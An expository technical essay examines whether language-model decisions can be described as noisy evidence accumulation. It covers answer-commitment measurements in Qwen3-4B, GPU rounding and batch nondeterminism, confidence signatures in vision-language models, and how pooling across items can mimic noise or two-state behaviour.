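A serious objection to this flexibility is that nothing can refute an accumulation-of-noise account if people may choose the ensemble after seeing the results. In the example, an author can make the activation look noisy by grouping the prompts by style, or clean by grouping them by answer.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) showed in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that diffusion and linear ballistic models can fit virtually any data if their parameters may vary between trials in any way. For a ballistic model with one response, this follows from T = D / V, where T is the response time, D the distance and V the rate. If the distance is 6, response times of 2, 3 and 6 seconds require rates of 3, 2 and 1, and any other set of times would require a different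 set of rates.

*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that this is why nobody had proposed such an unrestricted model in more than half a century. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, add that the unfalsifiable cases have little or no noise during a trial and attribute the variation to differences between trials that the modeler can choose freely. This defends the ordinary diffusion model well, but the defense is weaker for an accumulation model of a greedy transformer, where all the variation lies between runs.

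The best answer is to specify the ensemble of prompts in advance. Someone studying a language model can list the prompts, assign their probabilities and then measure the activations directly, whereas psychologists usually have to infer the rates in a ballistic model from the same responses the rates are supposed to explain.

Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Starns that shows what a fair test might look like. People judged whether a display contained more or fewer than 50 asterisks, and Starns controlled how widely the numbers varied in each condition. The variability that the diffusion model estimated from people's responses was higher in the conditions where Starns had introduced more. Someone making a claim about noise in a transformer could likewise name the differences that count as noise and make a testable prediction about how the outputs will change as those differences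 grow.

### Why the same ending is not evidence of commitment

Determinism causes a separate problem for the early-decision reading. Suppose a researcher interrupts a greedy run halfway through a model's reasoning, lets it continue greedily, and gets the same final answer as before. The researcher then repeats this from every earlier token with the same result. Deterministic greedy decoding reproduces the original run from any point where it is interrupted, so the test does not show that the model had settled on its answer from the beginning.

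The answer could not have changed, because the text at the point of interruption is the same as in the original run, so the same token has the highest logit. Adding that token produces the text that the original run had one step later, and the same reasoning applies at every step until the end. Zhang and colleagues give this proof in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and conclude that a constant answer along a greedy path follows from determinism and is not evidence of early commitment. The test would give the same result for any token in the response, including punctuation.

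An output can be determined before anything in the system represents it. After someone types 347 × 29 into a calculator, the result can only be 10,063, but no part of the calculator holds that number until it has done the multiplication. Commitment requires an internal state that already favours one output and would keep favouring it across a specified set of variations. To test for commitment, researchers have to look beyond the greedy path by changing something or examining continuations the decoder did not choose.

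### When an answer becomes stable in Qwen3-4B

Zhang and colleagues examined other continuations. At every token before the answer, they calculated how probable the model considered a complete phrase such as "Verdict: yes" as the next piece of text, and did the same for "Verdict: no". Their measure is

δ = log P(yes phrase | text so far) − log P(no phrase | text so far)

If the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.002, δ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If we rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1, "yes" gets about 91%. When each answer is a single token, δ is the logit margin between them.

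In the middle of the reasoning, neither phrase is likely to come next. The measure avoids the tautology because it compares two phrases that the greedy decoder would not write at that point. Its result also depends on which phrases are chosen. In a later run, Zhang and colleagues scored the bare labels instead of the full phrases, and the favoured answer changed in 11% of the states they compared under one prompt format and in none under another.

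They define the commitment time as the earliest token before the answer at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and after which the favoured answer does not change before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the answer.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with greedy decoding. In three versions of the task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally the verdict. In the fourth version, it had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another. The table gives the results and, as a rough comparison, the average lead one would expect if the favoured answer switched at random at the observed average rate, with no minimum size for δ.

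| Task | Tokens before the answer | Mean lead | Mean changes of favoured answer | Lead from random switching | Mean lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 4.3 | about 10 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 6.6 | about 8 | 4.7 |
| Same question, other answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 2.4 | about 15 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 1.6 | about 18 | 13.7 |

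The mean leads of 17 to 31 tokens are less impressive than they look. Commitment time is defined using only tokens before the answer, so any response that has one has a lead of at least one token, and only the size of the lead is informative. Even random switching ends with a stretch in which the favoured answer stays the same, and that stretch always counts as a lead because the definition works backwards from the outcome. The observed leads are longer than random switching would give, but the difference is small with the alternative answer words. The figure for random switching also assumes that every response switches at the same rate, and it would be higher if some responses switched much less than others.

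For the questions about even sums, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens. By then the model may already have written the total, and it states whether the total is even or odd in the line before the verdict. In the stricter rerun, which used templates designed to make every answer machine-readable, the leads on these questions were 3.5 to 4.7 tokens. If those templates kept the line with "even" or "odd", the lead may be little more than the gap between that word and the verdict.

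Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that didn't use the outcome. It declared a commitment as soon as δ reached a size of 2 and the three latest available values indicated the same answer. On the even-sum questions, the rule usually fired at the very start of the response and was right only 51 to 52% of the time, so large early values of δ were almost useless for predicting the answer. Rules tuned on some responses and tested on others did much better, but most didn't fire until the response was at least 65% complete.

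The comparison question gives better evidence of an early preference. On that question, the simple rule was right 95% of the time, again from near the start, and the favoured answer rarely changed. The preference was for the answer the model would eventually write, even if that answer was wrong. In eight responses, the model settled on a wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before giving it.

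All of this concerns stability along a single path. A δ that stays at 2.5 for twenty tokens meets the definition, but it might have been −1 with a differently worded prompt. Researchers have to disturb the preference to find out how firm it was.

In a small initial steering experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at the last position, in a direction associated with δ, and recalculated δ. With the strongest push at layer 24, δ moved in the intended direction in 68% of cases, by 0.115 on average. The average distance to the point where the favoured answer would change was about 2.58, more than twenty times the average shift. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and none of the final answers they checked changed.

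A committed model would resist a push this weak, but so would almost any other model. The result shows that the chosen direction has some influence on δ. A test of commitment would apply equally strong pushes before and after the supposed commitment time and check whether the later ones changed fewer answers. Zhang and colleagues leave such a comparison to future work.

### What could count as a threshold

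In the accumulator model, reaching the threshold ends the build-up and sets the time of the movement. A standard transformer always runs through the same fixed number of layers, however large the margin becomes, so there is no waiting time to explain.

The closest equivalent within a pass is a change in which token leads. With the logit lens, a researcher can track the gap between two candidates across layers and see when the lead changes, but it may change back. Suppose token A is ahead of token B by 0.5 at layer 10 and by 1.2 at layer 20, then finishes 0.3 behind at layer 32. An accumulator with a threshold of 1 would have chosen A, but the transformer outputs B because greedy decoding uses only the final ranking. A researcher can identify the decisive change of lead only afterwards, by checking that no later layer reversed it.

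Something closer to the original threshold exists across token positions. When a model reasons freely before answering, the length of the reasoning varies, and the answer begins when a token that opens the answer gets the highest logit. The timing of this event needs explaining, as the timing of a movement does. The templates in the Qwen3-4B experiment largely fixed that timing, so the experiment measured which answer the model favoured, not what triggered the answer. The minimum size of 2 for δ is also not a threshold inside the model. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 8, the mean leads fell to between 14 and 21 tokens, but the model's behaviour did not change.

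The selection problem from the readiness potential can also arise within a forward pass, without any early stopping. Suppose again that 32 layers each add an amount to the gap between A and B, and that across prompts these amounts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Each prompt fixes all 32 amounts. Averaged over only the prompts on which A wins, the gap rises in a straight line from zero to about 2.3 at layer 16 and 4.5 at layer 32, although its average over all prompts is zero at every layer.

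The sign of the gap would also predict the output well before the last layer, matching it for two-thirds of prompts at layer 8, three-quarters at layer 16 and five-sixths at layer 24. A classifier trained on these activations would therefore become steadily more accurate with depth, even though no layer had settled the answer. If the model had committed to an answer by layer 16, the leading answer would change after that layer for far fewer than a quarter of prompts, and it would usually stay the same despite changes to the features the researcher had declared irrelevant.

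## Rounding error and server load

Computers round almost every intermediate result, and the same prompt sent twice to the same model can produce different texts even with greedy decoding. Rounding error can therefore vary while the weights, prompt and decoding rule stay fixed, which makes it the closest counterpart to trial-to-trial variation in a brain.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1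 first gives a total that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same stored number.

Most numbers in a forward pass are sums of hundreds or thousands of products. The graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores, and the best way to divide it depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A large batch gives each core enough whole sums to compute. With a small batch, many cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, send the pieces to different cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, so the logits for one request can depend slightly on how many other requests arrived at the same time.

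### A deterministic server with unpredictable results

People often blame this variation on chance differences in which core finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He with the AI company of that name, rejects this explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. The article sets out four statements that are all true together, where a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU:

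1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.
2. All the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic.
3. The forward pass on a server that handles many requests is deterministic too.
4. Anyone who uses that server nevertheless gets nondeterministic results.

The third and fourth statements are compatible because the server's input is everyone's requests, while each user knows only their own. Other people's requests are noise to that user, but someone with a complete record of the requests and how the server grouped them could reproduce every bit of the output.

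Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 texts had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

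That fix may not be enough on every system. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked models to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems. On their own server, with batch-invariant kernels, repeated requests gave different rankings 1.28% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.75% under load. They also sent byte-identical requests to four commercial providers, where repeated rankings typically agreed 74 to 88% of the time. They could not determine how much of the commercial variation came from batching.

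Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH500 benchmark, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the model produced different text in at least two of the combinations for more than 90% of the problems, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

### When an error changes the chosen token

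Suppose token A has the highest logit and token B the second highest, with a margin of g between them. A different order of addition changes A's logit by e_A and B's by e_B, so the new gap is

g + e_A − e_B

B overtakes A when e_B − e_A is greater than g. An error that moves both logits equally doesn't change the gap, and one that raises A relative to B widens it. If no logit changes by more than ε, the gap between any two tokens changes by at most 2ε, so the top token stays the same if it leads by more than 2ε.

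Suppose the error on the gap, e_B − e_A, follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. A margin of 0.02 is two standard deviations, so the choice flips 2.3% of the time. If a response contains ten such near-ties with independent errors, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰, or about 21%. The risk falls quickly as the margin grows, to about one in 3.5 million per choice at a margin of 0.05.

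The standard deviation in this formula must be that of the gap between the two logits. If each logit had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.014, and a margin of 0.02 would flip 7.9% of the time.

### Measured margins and errors

An error of 0.01 is realistic for FP16, a 16-bit format with steps eight times finer than BF16's. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen2.5 model on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. The change in the gap between the top two tokens had a standard deviation of 0.0105 in FP16, 0.084 in BF16 and 0.000012 in FP32. In one FP16 test with 32,640 choices, batching flipped 62, all among the 1,405 choices with a gap below 0.05. Running the sequences alone a second time flipped none.

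Most margins are far larger than these errors. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of GPU and found median margins of 4 to 19, depending on the model. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and changing the GPU moved the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16. Long responses contain enough of these low-margin positions for flips to be common. Depending on the model and the task, 31 to 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. On a single GPU, where only the batch composition changed, 0 to 25% of pairs of runs differed.

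Cooper and colleagues found that, for x below 0.1, the share of positions with a margin under x is roughly proportional to x. Making the errors ten times smaller therefore makes flips about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

They also predicted how often texts would diverge by treating margins and errors as independent random draws. An error flips the choice if it exceeds the margin and has the right sign, so the chance of a flip at one token, p, is half the chance that the error exceeds the margin. Over L tokens, the chance of divergence is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. For example, if 0.6% of margins are smaller than a typical error, p is 0.3% and a 500-token response diverges about 78% of the time. Across 18 combinations of model, task and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5.

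Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model with a penalty for small margins, and the share of responses that diverged under batching fell to 38.1%, compared with 53.8% under ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, 0.125, because the training had not changed the size of the rounding error. Because the experiment changed the margins directly, it supports the margin condition better than a correlation would, although accuracy also fell by about three percentage points.

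A change in the prompt can easily be mistaken for rounding noise in such comparisons. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt differs between runs on different days. Cooper and colleagues found that the date change produced divergence of up to 37.6% in cases that otherwise showed none, and they held the date constant in their experiments.

### Chaos at very small scales

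Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, added tiny perturbations to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and found three regimes. The smallest perturbations disappear in the rounding, and every bit of the final vector stays the same. In the second regime, which they call chaotic, slightly larger perturbations survive, and rounding in the early layers can amplify them more than a millionfold. The amount of amplification hardly depends on the perturbation's direction. When the perturbations are larger still, rounding matters little and the response reflects the model's actual sensitivity to its input.

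The amplification is smaller in absolute terms because the perturbations start out so small. The largest changes Islam and colleagues report in the final vector during these tests were between 0.0001 and 0.015. The margins averaged 0.5 to 1.0 and barely changed.

One experiment studied flips by adjusting the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. It then moved the input across a grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ and recorded the top token at each point. About 16% of neighbouring pairs had different top tokens, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. A single straight boundary would have given less than 1%, and independent coin tosses 50%. The outcome near a tie is therefore highly irregular, but less irregular than pure chance.

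### Treating a deterministic error as random

Numerical analysts were debating whether to model rounding errors as random long before language models. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, model them as random but acknowledge the objection that they apparently don't behave that way. Treating the errors as random gives a much less pessimistic estimate. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) describes a result by Higham and Mary that if the errors are independent and average zero, the bound on the total grows with the square root of the number of operations. For 10,000 operations, that means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls its own random model "only a rule of thumb" for ordinary rounding. The model is accurate for stochastic rounding,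 where the computer rounds up or down at random.

For a language model, the random model of rounding error works fairly well over millions of positions in many responses, as the predictions by Cooper and colleagues show, but less well for repeated runs at a single position. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order each time. With sequences of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any size they tried. They describe the error as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than noise. If that is right, the 8 runs in 1,000 that produced "New York City" mainly reflect how often the server's load led to a particular path, and the number would change with the traffic.

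The normal distribution is also only an approximation. About half of the 16-bit errors in the same study were exactly zero. If margins below 0.05 are evenly spread, normally distributed errors with the measured standard deviation would flip about 8% of choices with such margins, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed 4.4%.

The mismatch was greater when Yashwanth (2025) multiplied random matrices in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*. Independent normal errors should have changed which output was largest in 1.36% of 10,000 BF16 trials, but this never happened. Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated across outputs, so they tend to move the largest outputs together. The evidence for this is weak because the measure of correlation adds up the absolute values of about a million estimated covariances. With 10,000 trials, estimation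 error alone would make independent normal errors look highly correlated on this measure. The largest output might instead have stayed the same because most of the errors were zero and a few were large.

Researchers can also add randomness themselves. Islam and colleagues estimated the model's sensitivity in one direction from a single tiny perturbation and got a figure above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. When they added small random disturbances to the input and averaged the results over 100 samples, the rounding errors largely cancelled, as random errors would, and the estimate settled near 600.

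### Breaking ties or driving a build-up

Rounding error accumulates within a forward pass because each layer starts from the rounded output of the previous one. Between two BF16 runs of the same prompt, the final gap between two answers' logits typically differs by less than 0.1. If that gap rises by several units across the layers, it does so in both runs, so rounding cannot be the cause. Rounding can change the outcome only when the rest of the computation leaves two tokens almost tied.

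The error could still drift over hundreds of tokens until it changed which token the model chose. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, looked for such a drift in five models. They ran each request in a batch and measured how far its keys and values, the stored vectors that later tokens use in attention, differed from those in a reference run that always added numbers in the same order. As in Libet's averaging, they aligned the records at the event of interest, here the first token on which the runs disagreed. If the error had drifted up to a threshold, the difference should ramp up before that token.

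Chu and colleagues found that the difference in the keys between two runs stayed nearly flat before the first different token, with a typical slope within 0.007 per token of zero in every model. At that token, the difference rose to between 12 and 60 times its earlier level, largely because the two runs were now processing different text. Only 0.3 to 1.3% of choices flipped, and in four of the five models the alternative was always among the top three candidates.

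These results favour tie-breaking, but they do not completely rule out a slow drift. A slope of 0.007 would add 0.7 over 100 tokens, which is similar to the typical difference in the keys before a flip (0.4 to 1.4). The measurement also covers the whole vector, so it could miss a small drift in the one direction that affects the choice.

A broken tie can have large effects later because the two runs have different inputs from then on. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, Yuan and colleagues found that the 7B model's response length typically had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across the 12 BF16 configurations. Rounding started these differences, but the changed text caused most of the later divergence.

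### Testing commitment against rounding error

If rounding error is the relevant noise, researchers can test for commitment by fixing the text up to some point and letting the model continue greedily with different batch sizes or hardware. Reruns in ideal arithmetic couldn't test this because they would always be identical. A committed model should give the same answer on nearly every run, even if the wording changes. If threshold crossing is the right account, the answers should vary and the runs should separate at near-ties. If accumulated rounding error causes the separation, the difference between runs should also grow beforehand, but Chu and colleagues found no sign of that.

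Passing the test would be weak evidence of commitment because the disturbance is so small. For single-token answers, the minimum δ of 2 that Zhang and colleagues used is more than thirty times the median BF16 shift that Cooper and colleagues measured. Almost any preference that large would survive, including one that a reworded prompt could easily reverse. Failing would be more informative because an answer that changes with server load was not settled when the runs diverged.

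Answers sometimes change. Across the 12 BF16 configurations, the 7B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points on MATH500 and 9.15 on AIME'24, which is nearly three problems out of 30. This fits the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared texts and answers problem by problem, with and without prefix caching, which reuses stored results for text that several prompts share and can alter the arithmetic. On school mathematics problems, caching changed 34 to 47% of the texts in three models, but only 1.1 to 2.0% of answers went from correct to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to correct.

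This could mean that the models had settled on their answers early, but a model that solves a problem correctly will reach the same answer through many wordings, even if nothing inside it favoured that answer at the start. Wrong answers would make a better test, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. If the same wrong answer kept appearing after the texts had diverged, the model might have favoured it from early on, or it might make the same mistake each time it reached a certain step. Probing the activations before the texts diverge could help distinguish these explanations.

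## Input variation that is irrelevant to the decision

Rounding typically changes the final gap between two answers by less than 0.1, so it can reverse only near-ties. Differences between inputs can change the gap by several units. Those that don't affect the correct answer are a natural candidate for noise.

To use this definition, a researcher first specifies the evidence, meaning the part of the input that bears on the correct answer. The researcher then creates many inputs with the same evidence and lets everything else vary according to a stated rule. For each input, the noise in an activation is its value minus the average over all inputs with that evidence. (In the variance decomposition given earlier, Z is the evidence and the noise is the variance within each group.)

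Suppose a model has to pick the larger of two circles, and moving the circles around the picture gives margins of 1, 3 and 5 in favour of the right answer. The average is 3, so the noise is −2, 0 and 2.

### Evidence plus noise

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, use this kind of variation as a substitute for the sensory noise in a brain. They studied models that accept images as well as text, and asked whether the logit margin between two answers carries the information needed to work out how likely the chosen answer is to be right. They start from a standard model of perceptual decisions:

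d = Δ + ε

Here Δ is the strength of the evidence, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The noise is ε, and d is the evidence as the system represents it. The sign of d determines the choice. The further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right.

When a person sees the same picture twice, ε takes a new value because the nervous system varies. A deterministic model has the same d both times. Kumaran and colleagues therefore generate many pictures with the same Δ, so that ε varies from picture to picture. They cannot observe d, so they check whether the logit margin behaves as d should. The model makes four predictions:

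1. The more strongly the evidence favours an answer, the more often the system chooses it.
2. The margin, with its sign, rises steadily with the evidence.
3. Among inputs with equally strong evidence, choices with larger margins are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the margin grows when the choice is right and shrinks when it is wrong.

Almost any model that can do the task will satisfy the first two predictions. The other predictions depend on variation among inputs with the same evidence. Psychologists call the last pattern the folded X, because the lines for right and wrong choices spread apart as the evidence gets stronger. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are as follows.

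| Strength of evidence | Share of choices that are wrong | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error at strength 2 requires the noise to be below −2. Normally distributed noise that falls below −2 rarely falls far below it, so the error is usually by a small margin.

The pattern therefore depends on the distribution of the noise. If large deviations became rarer at a constant exponential rate, errors would have the same average margin at every strength. If a few pictures produced very large deviations toward the wrong answer, the average margin on errors could even rise with strength. ε does not have to be random, and neither does the noise in the accumulator simulations. A list of fixed deviations, one for each picture, gives the same averages if it has the same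 distribution.

### Judging contrast, size and shape

In the main task, the model received two patches of visual noise side by side and had to pick the one with the higher contrast. Their contrast differed by up to about 0.40, around a baseline of 0.28. Every picture used new random seeds, so the fine texture changed even when the contrast difference did not. Kumaran and colleagues also swapped the two response letters on half the trials, so that a preference for one letter could not look like a preference for one side. In a second task, the model compared two circles that the researchers had shifted by up to 6 pixels in each direction. In a third, it classified a shape as angular or round while the shape's size and position varied slightly.

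Qwen 2.5 7B satisfied all four predictions in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the slope of the margin against evidence strength was +8.08 for correct choices and −1.11 for errors. Over a contrast difference of 0.40, the margin therefore rose by about 3.2 logits when the model was right and fell by about 0.4 when it was wrong. Among trials with similar evidence strength, each extra unit of margin multiplied the odds of being right by about 62 for contrast, 4.3 for size and 7.2 for shape.

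Those odds may be somewhat too high, because Kumaran and colleagues divided the trials into only four ranges of strength. Within a range, the easier pictures tend to produce both larger margins and more correct answers. They checked for this in a different task and model (Gemma 3 12B) by also including the exact strength, and the effect barely changed.

Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 also showed the folded X in every perceptual task analysed, except for Gemma 3 on contrast, where its margin on errors was flat instead of falling.

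The variation between pictures also predicted whether Qwen later withheld its answer. Kumaran and colleagues showed it each contrast picture again with its own answer, and told it to withhold the answer unless the chance of being right was at least 60%. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the rest were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. Among pictures of similar strength, it withheld answers with small margins more often. The second prompt contained the same picture, so the same irrelevant features could have affected both decisions, and the result doesn't show that the model used its earlier margin.

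All of these measurements come from the final logits. The deviation for a given picture might enter at the first layer and stay fixed, or it might build up across all the layers. The folded X would look the same either way, so it cannot distinguish the noisy accumulator from the ballistic model.

### Confident errors in complex scenes

The full pattern disappeared when the evidence for an answer was harder to describe on a single scale. Kumaran and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and asked whether two groups had equal numbers of objects or whether a certain object was present. They varied the difficulty by blurring the pictures.

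At a given level of blur, answers with larger margins were still more often correct. Correct answers also had larger margins in sharper pictures. But the margin on errors did not fall with sharpness in the way the folded X requires. Its slope per standard deviation of sharpness was +0.059 on counting and +0.019 on presence for Qwen, and −0.089 on counting and +0.136 on presence for Gemini Flash 3. Kumaran and colleagues describe these slopes as flat or modestly positive.

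They don't regard the missing folded X as a failure of the theory. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it affects the evidence inside the model. They suggest that the model may use irrelevant information, ignore relevant information, or combine the evidence suboptimally. Their position is reasonable, but it weakens the test. If a missing folded X doesn't count against the theory when the evidence is poorly understood, then finding a folded X in those cases is only weak support for it.

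Another possible explanation is that some questions mislead the model for reasons unrelated to blur. Qwen's 34,000 counting trials came from only 1,000 questions, each shown at 34 levels of blur, so these questions will produce confident errors even in the sharpest pictures. As sharper pictures eliminate the other errors, these make up a larger share of the rest, which would keep the errors' average margin from falling.

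A similar issue arises in a memory task where Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which of two cities had the larger population, using 50,000 pairs drawn from 5,000 cities. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but the folded X was present, with slopes of +0.304 and −0.145 for each doubling of the population ratio. The large variation at a given ratio comes from differences in which cities the model compares, though Kumaran and colleagues describe it as trial-to-trial noise in the recalled evidence. A city appeared in 20 pairs on average, and if the model overestimates its population, it will probably do so in all of them.

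### Differences between items that look like two states

Mistaking differences between items for variation between trials can produce false conclusions about how a decision happens. Van Rooyen demonstrates this with a test that neuroscientists designed for brain recordings. The test is based on a theory that information becomes available throughout the brain in an all-or-none event. If the theory is right, repeating the same barely audible sound should produce two clusters of brain responses, one for trials where the sound triggered this event and one for trials where it did not. The alternative is a single cluster that shifts smoothly as the sound gets louder. The test fits a statistical model of each pattern and checks which better predicts held-out data.

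If activity in a language model fell into two clusters, it would look much like commitment, with one settled state or the other and little in between. In van Rooyen's version for language models, the prompt contains zero to eight clues about an unnamed concept, such as an animal. A decoder reduces the activations at one layer to a single number. The variation comes from which clues appear, where they appear and what text surrounds them.

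The brain test's smooth model gives every item the same threshold, the amount of evidence at which the response is halfway up. But concepts may well have different thresholds. Suppose responses rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and half the concepts have a threshold of two clues and the other half six. With four clues, an S-shaped (logistic) curve of moderate steepness gives about 0.88 for the first half and 0.12 for the second. The pooled responses form two clusters, although no concept switches between two states.

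To measure how often this misleads the test, van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which responses varied smoothly, 1,000 at each of twelve settings. Each dataset had 64 concepts with 168 trials per concept. Applying the brain test's two models unchanged gave a false result of two states in 989 datasets. Of these, 651 came from the setting with the widest spread of thresholds, a standard deviation of two clues, where the other 349 datasets were inconclusive. Another 337 came from the setting where concepts differed most in how widely their responses varied, and one came from a milder version of that setting. None came from the settings without differences between concepts.

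The overall figure of 989 depends on the mix of settings van Rooyen chose, so it is not a general error rate. The 651 is more informative because it shows that one plausible kind of variation can make the test wrong most of the time.

The adapted test allows concepts to differ in their thresholds and in the spread of their responses. It treats the concept, not the trial, as the unit of sampling, and makes predictions for concepts it has not fitted. It found two states in none of the 12,000 smooth datasets and in 599 of the 600 datasets that had two. The result for the remaining dataset was inconclusive.

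These results are impressive but come from favourable conditions. All the smooth datasets came from models that the adapted test could fit, and none gave a result close to the boundary between the two decisions. The test's 95% intervals were often too narrow. Van Rooyen counted how many contained the average estimate for their setting, and at six of the twelve settings fewer than 90% did. The lowest share was 21.6%, at the setting where concepts differed most in their spread, though a few extreme datasets made the average unreliable there. The decisions were still correct because the estimates lay far from zero. Closer to zero, narrow intervals could easily turn an inconclusive result into a false one, and van Rooyen says that the test cannot support a confirmatory decision until the intervals are fixed.

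Pooling can also hide a real jump. Van Rooyen notes that a result favouring the smooth model is compatible with an all-or-none change in each concept if the concepts have different thresholds. The same applies across layers. If the gap between two answers jumps from 0 to 4 at a single layer for each prompt, and that layer is equally likely to be any from 9 to 24, the average over prompts climbs by 0.25 per layer. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the evidence had accumulated gradually.

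The remedy is to vary the irrelevant features many times for each item, which separates the differences between items' averages from the variation around each average. In the city task, for example, the researchers could describe the same pair of cities in many ways. If Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, that would be a stable mistake about those cities.

### Irrelevant to whom?

A feature that is irrelevant to the correct answer may strongly influence the model's answer. Calling the feature noise seems wrong if the model uses it the same way every time, because the resulting errors follow a rule and anyone who knew the rule could predict them.

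Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) similarly argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that, on complex tasks, most variability in behaviour comes from imperfect computation in the brain, not from random activity in neurons. One of their examples is a politician who receives two polls each week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the polls weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but the politician weights them equally. If true support is steady at 60%, the politician's formula, though deterministic, raises the standard deviation of the estimate from about 1.5 percentage points to about 2.6.

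In this example, the poor formula amplifies existing sampling error. Beck and colleagues also describe a case with no random noise. A program classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with simplified versions of each digit's possible shapes. If someone rotates a 2 far enough, the simplification breaks down and the program classifies it as a 3. They count the rotation as external noise because it is irrelevant to the digit's identity, but the error comes from the program's method.

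The contrast task is closer to the rotated 2 than it first appears. Kumaran and colleagues compare the changing texture to random-dot displays, where viewers judge the overall direction of a cloud of dots and the particular dots change each time. An unlucky set of dots can weaken the evidence, but Kumaran and colleagues rescaled every patch to exactly the intended contrast. Apart from small losses when the computer stores the pixels, a program that measured each patch's contrast would never make a mistake, whatever the texture. Qwen's errors therefore come almost entirely from how it processes the pictures.

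A consistent rule can look random to someone who measures only the strength of the evidence. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, showed participants coloured balls drawn from one of two jars and asked which jar they came from. In one condition, the rarer colour, say red, made up 20% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other. One red ball in a draw of ten favours the 10% jar by odds of about 1.4 to 1, and no red balls in a draw of two favours it by about 1.3 to 1. A person who picks the 20% jar whenever a red ball appears will get the first case wrong and the second right. The evidence is slightly stronger in the first case, so these choices look erratic when plotted against the strength of the evidence.

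Eissa and colleagues use "noise" only for variation unrelated to the particular balls. They use "variance" for systematic reactions to the sample that the strength of the evidence doesn't capture. Of the 198 people they analysed, 45% followed simple rules like this one in that condition, according to the best-fitting models. By their definitions, a greedy language model has variance but no noise.

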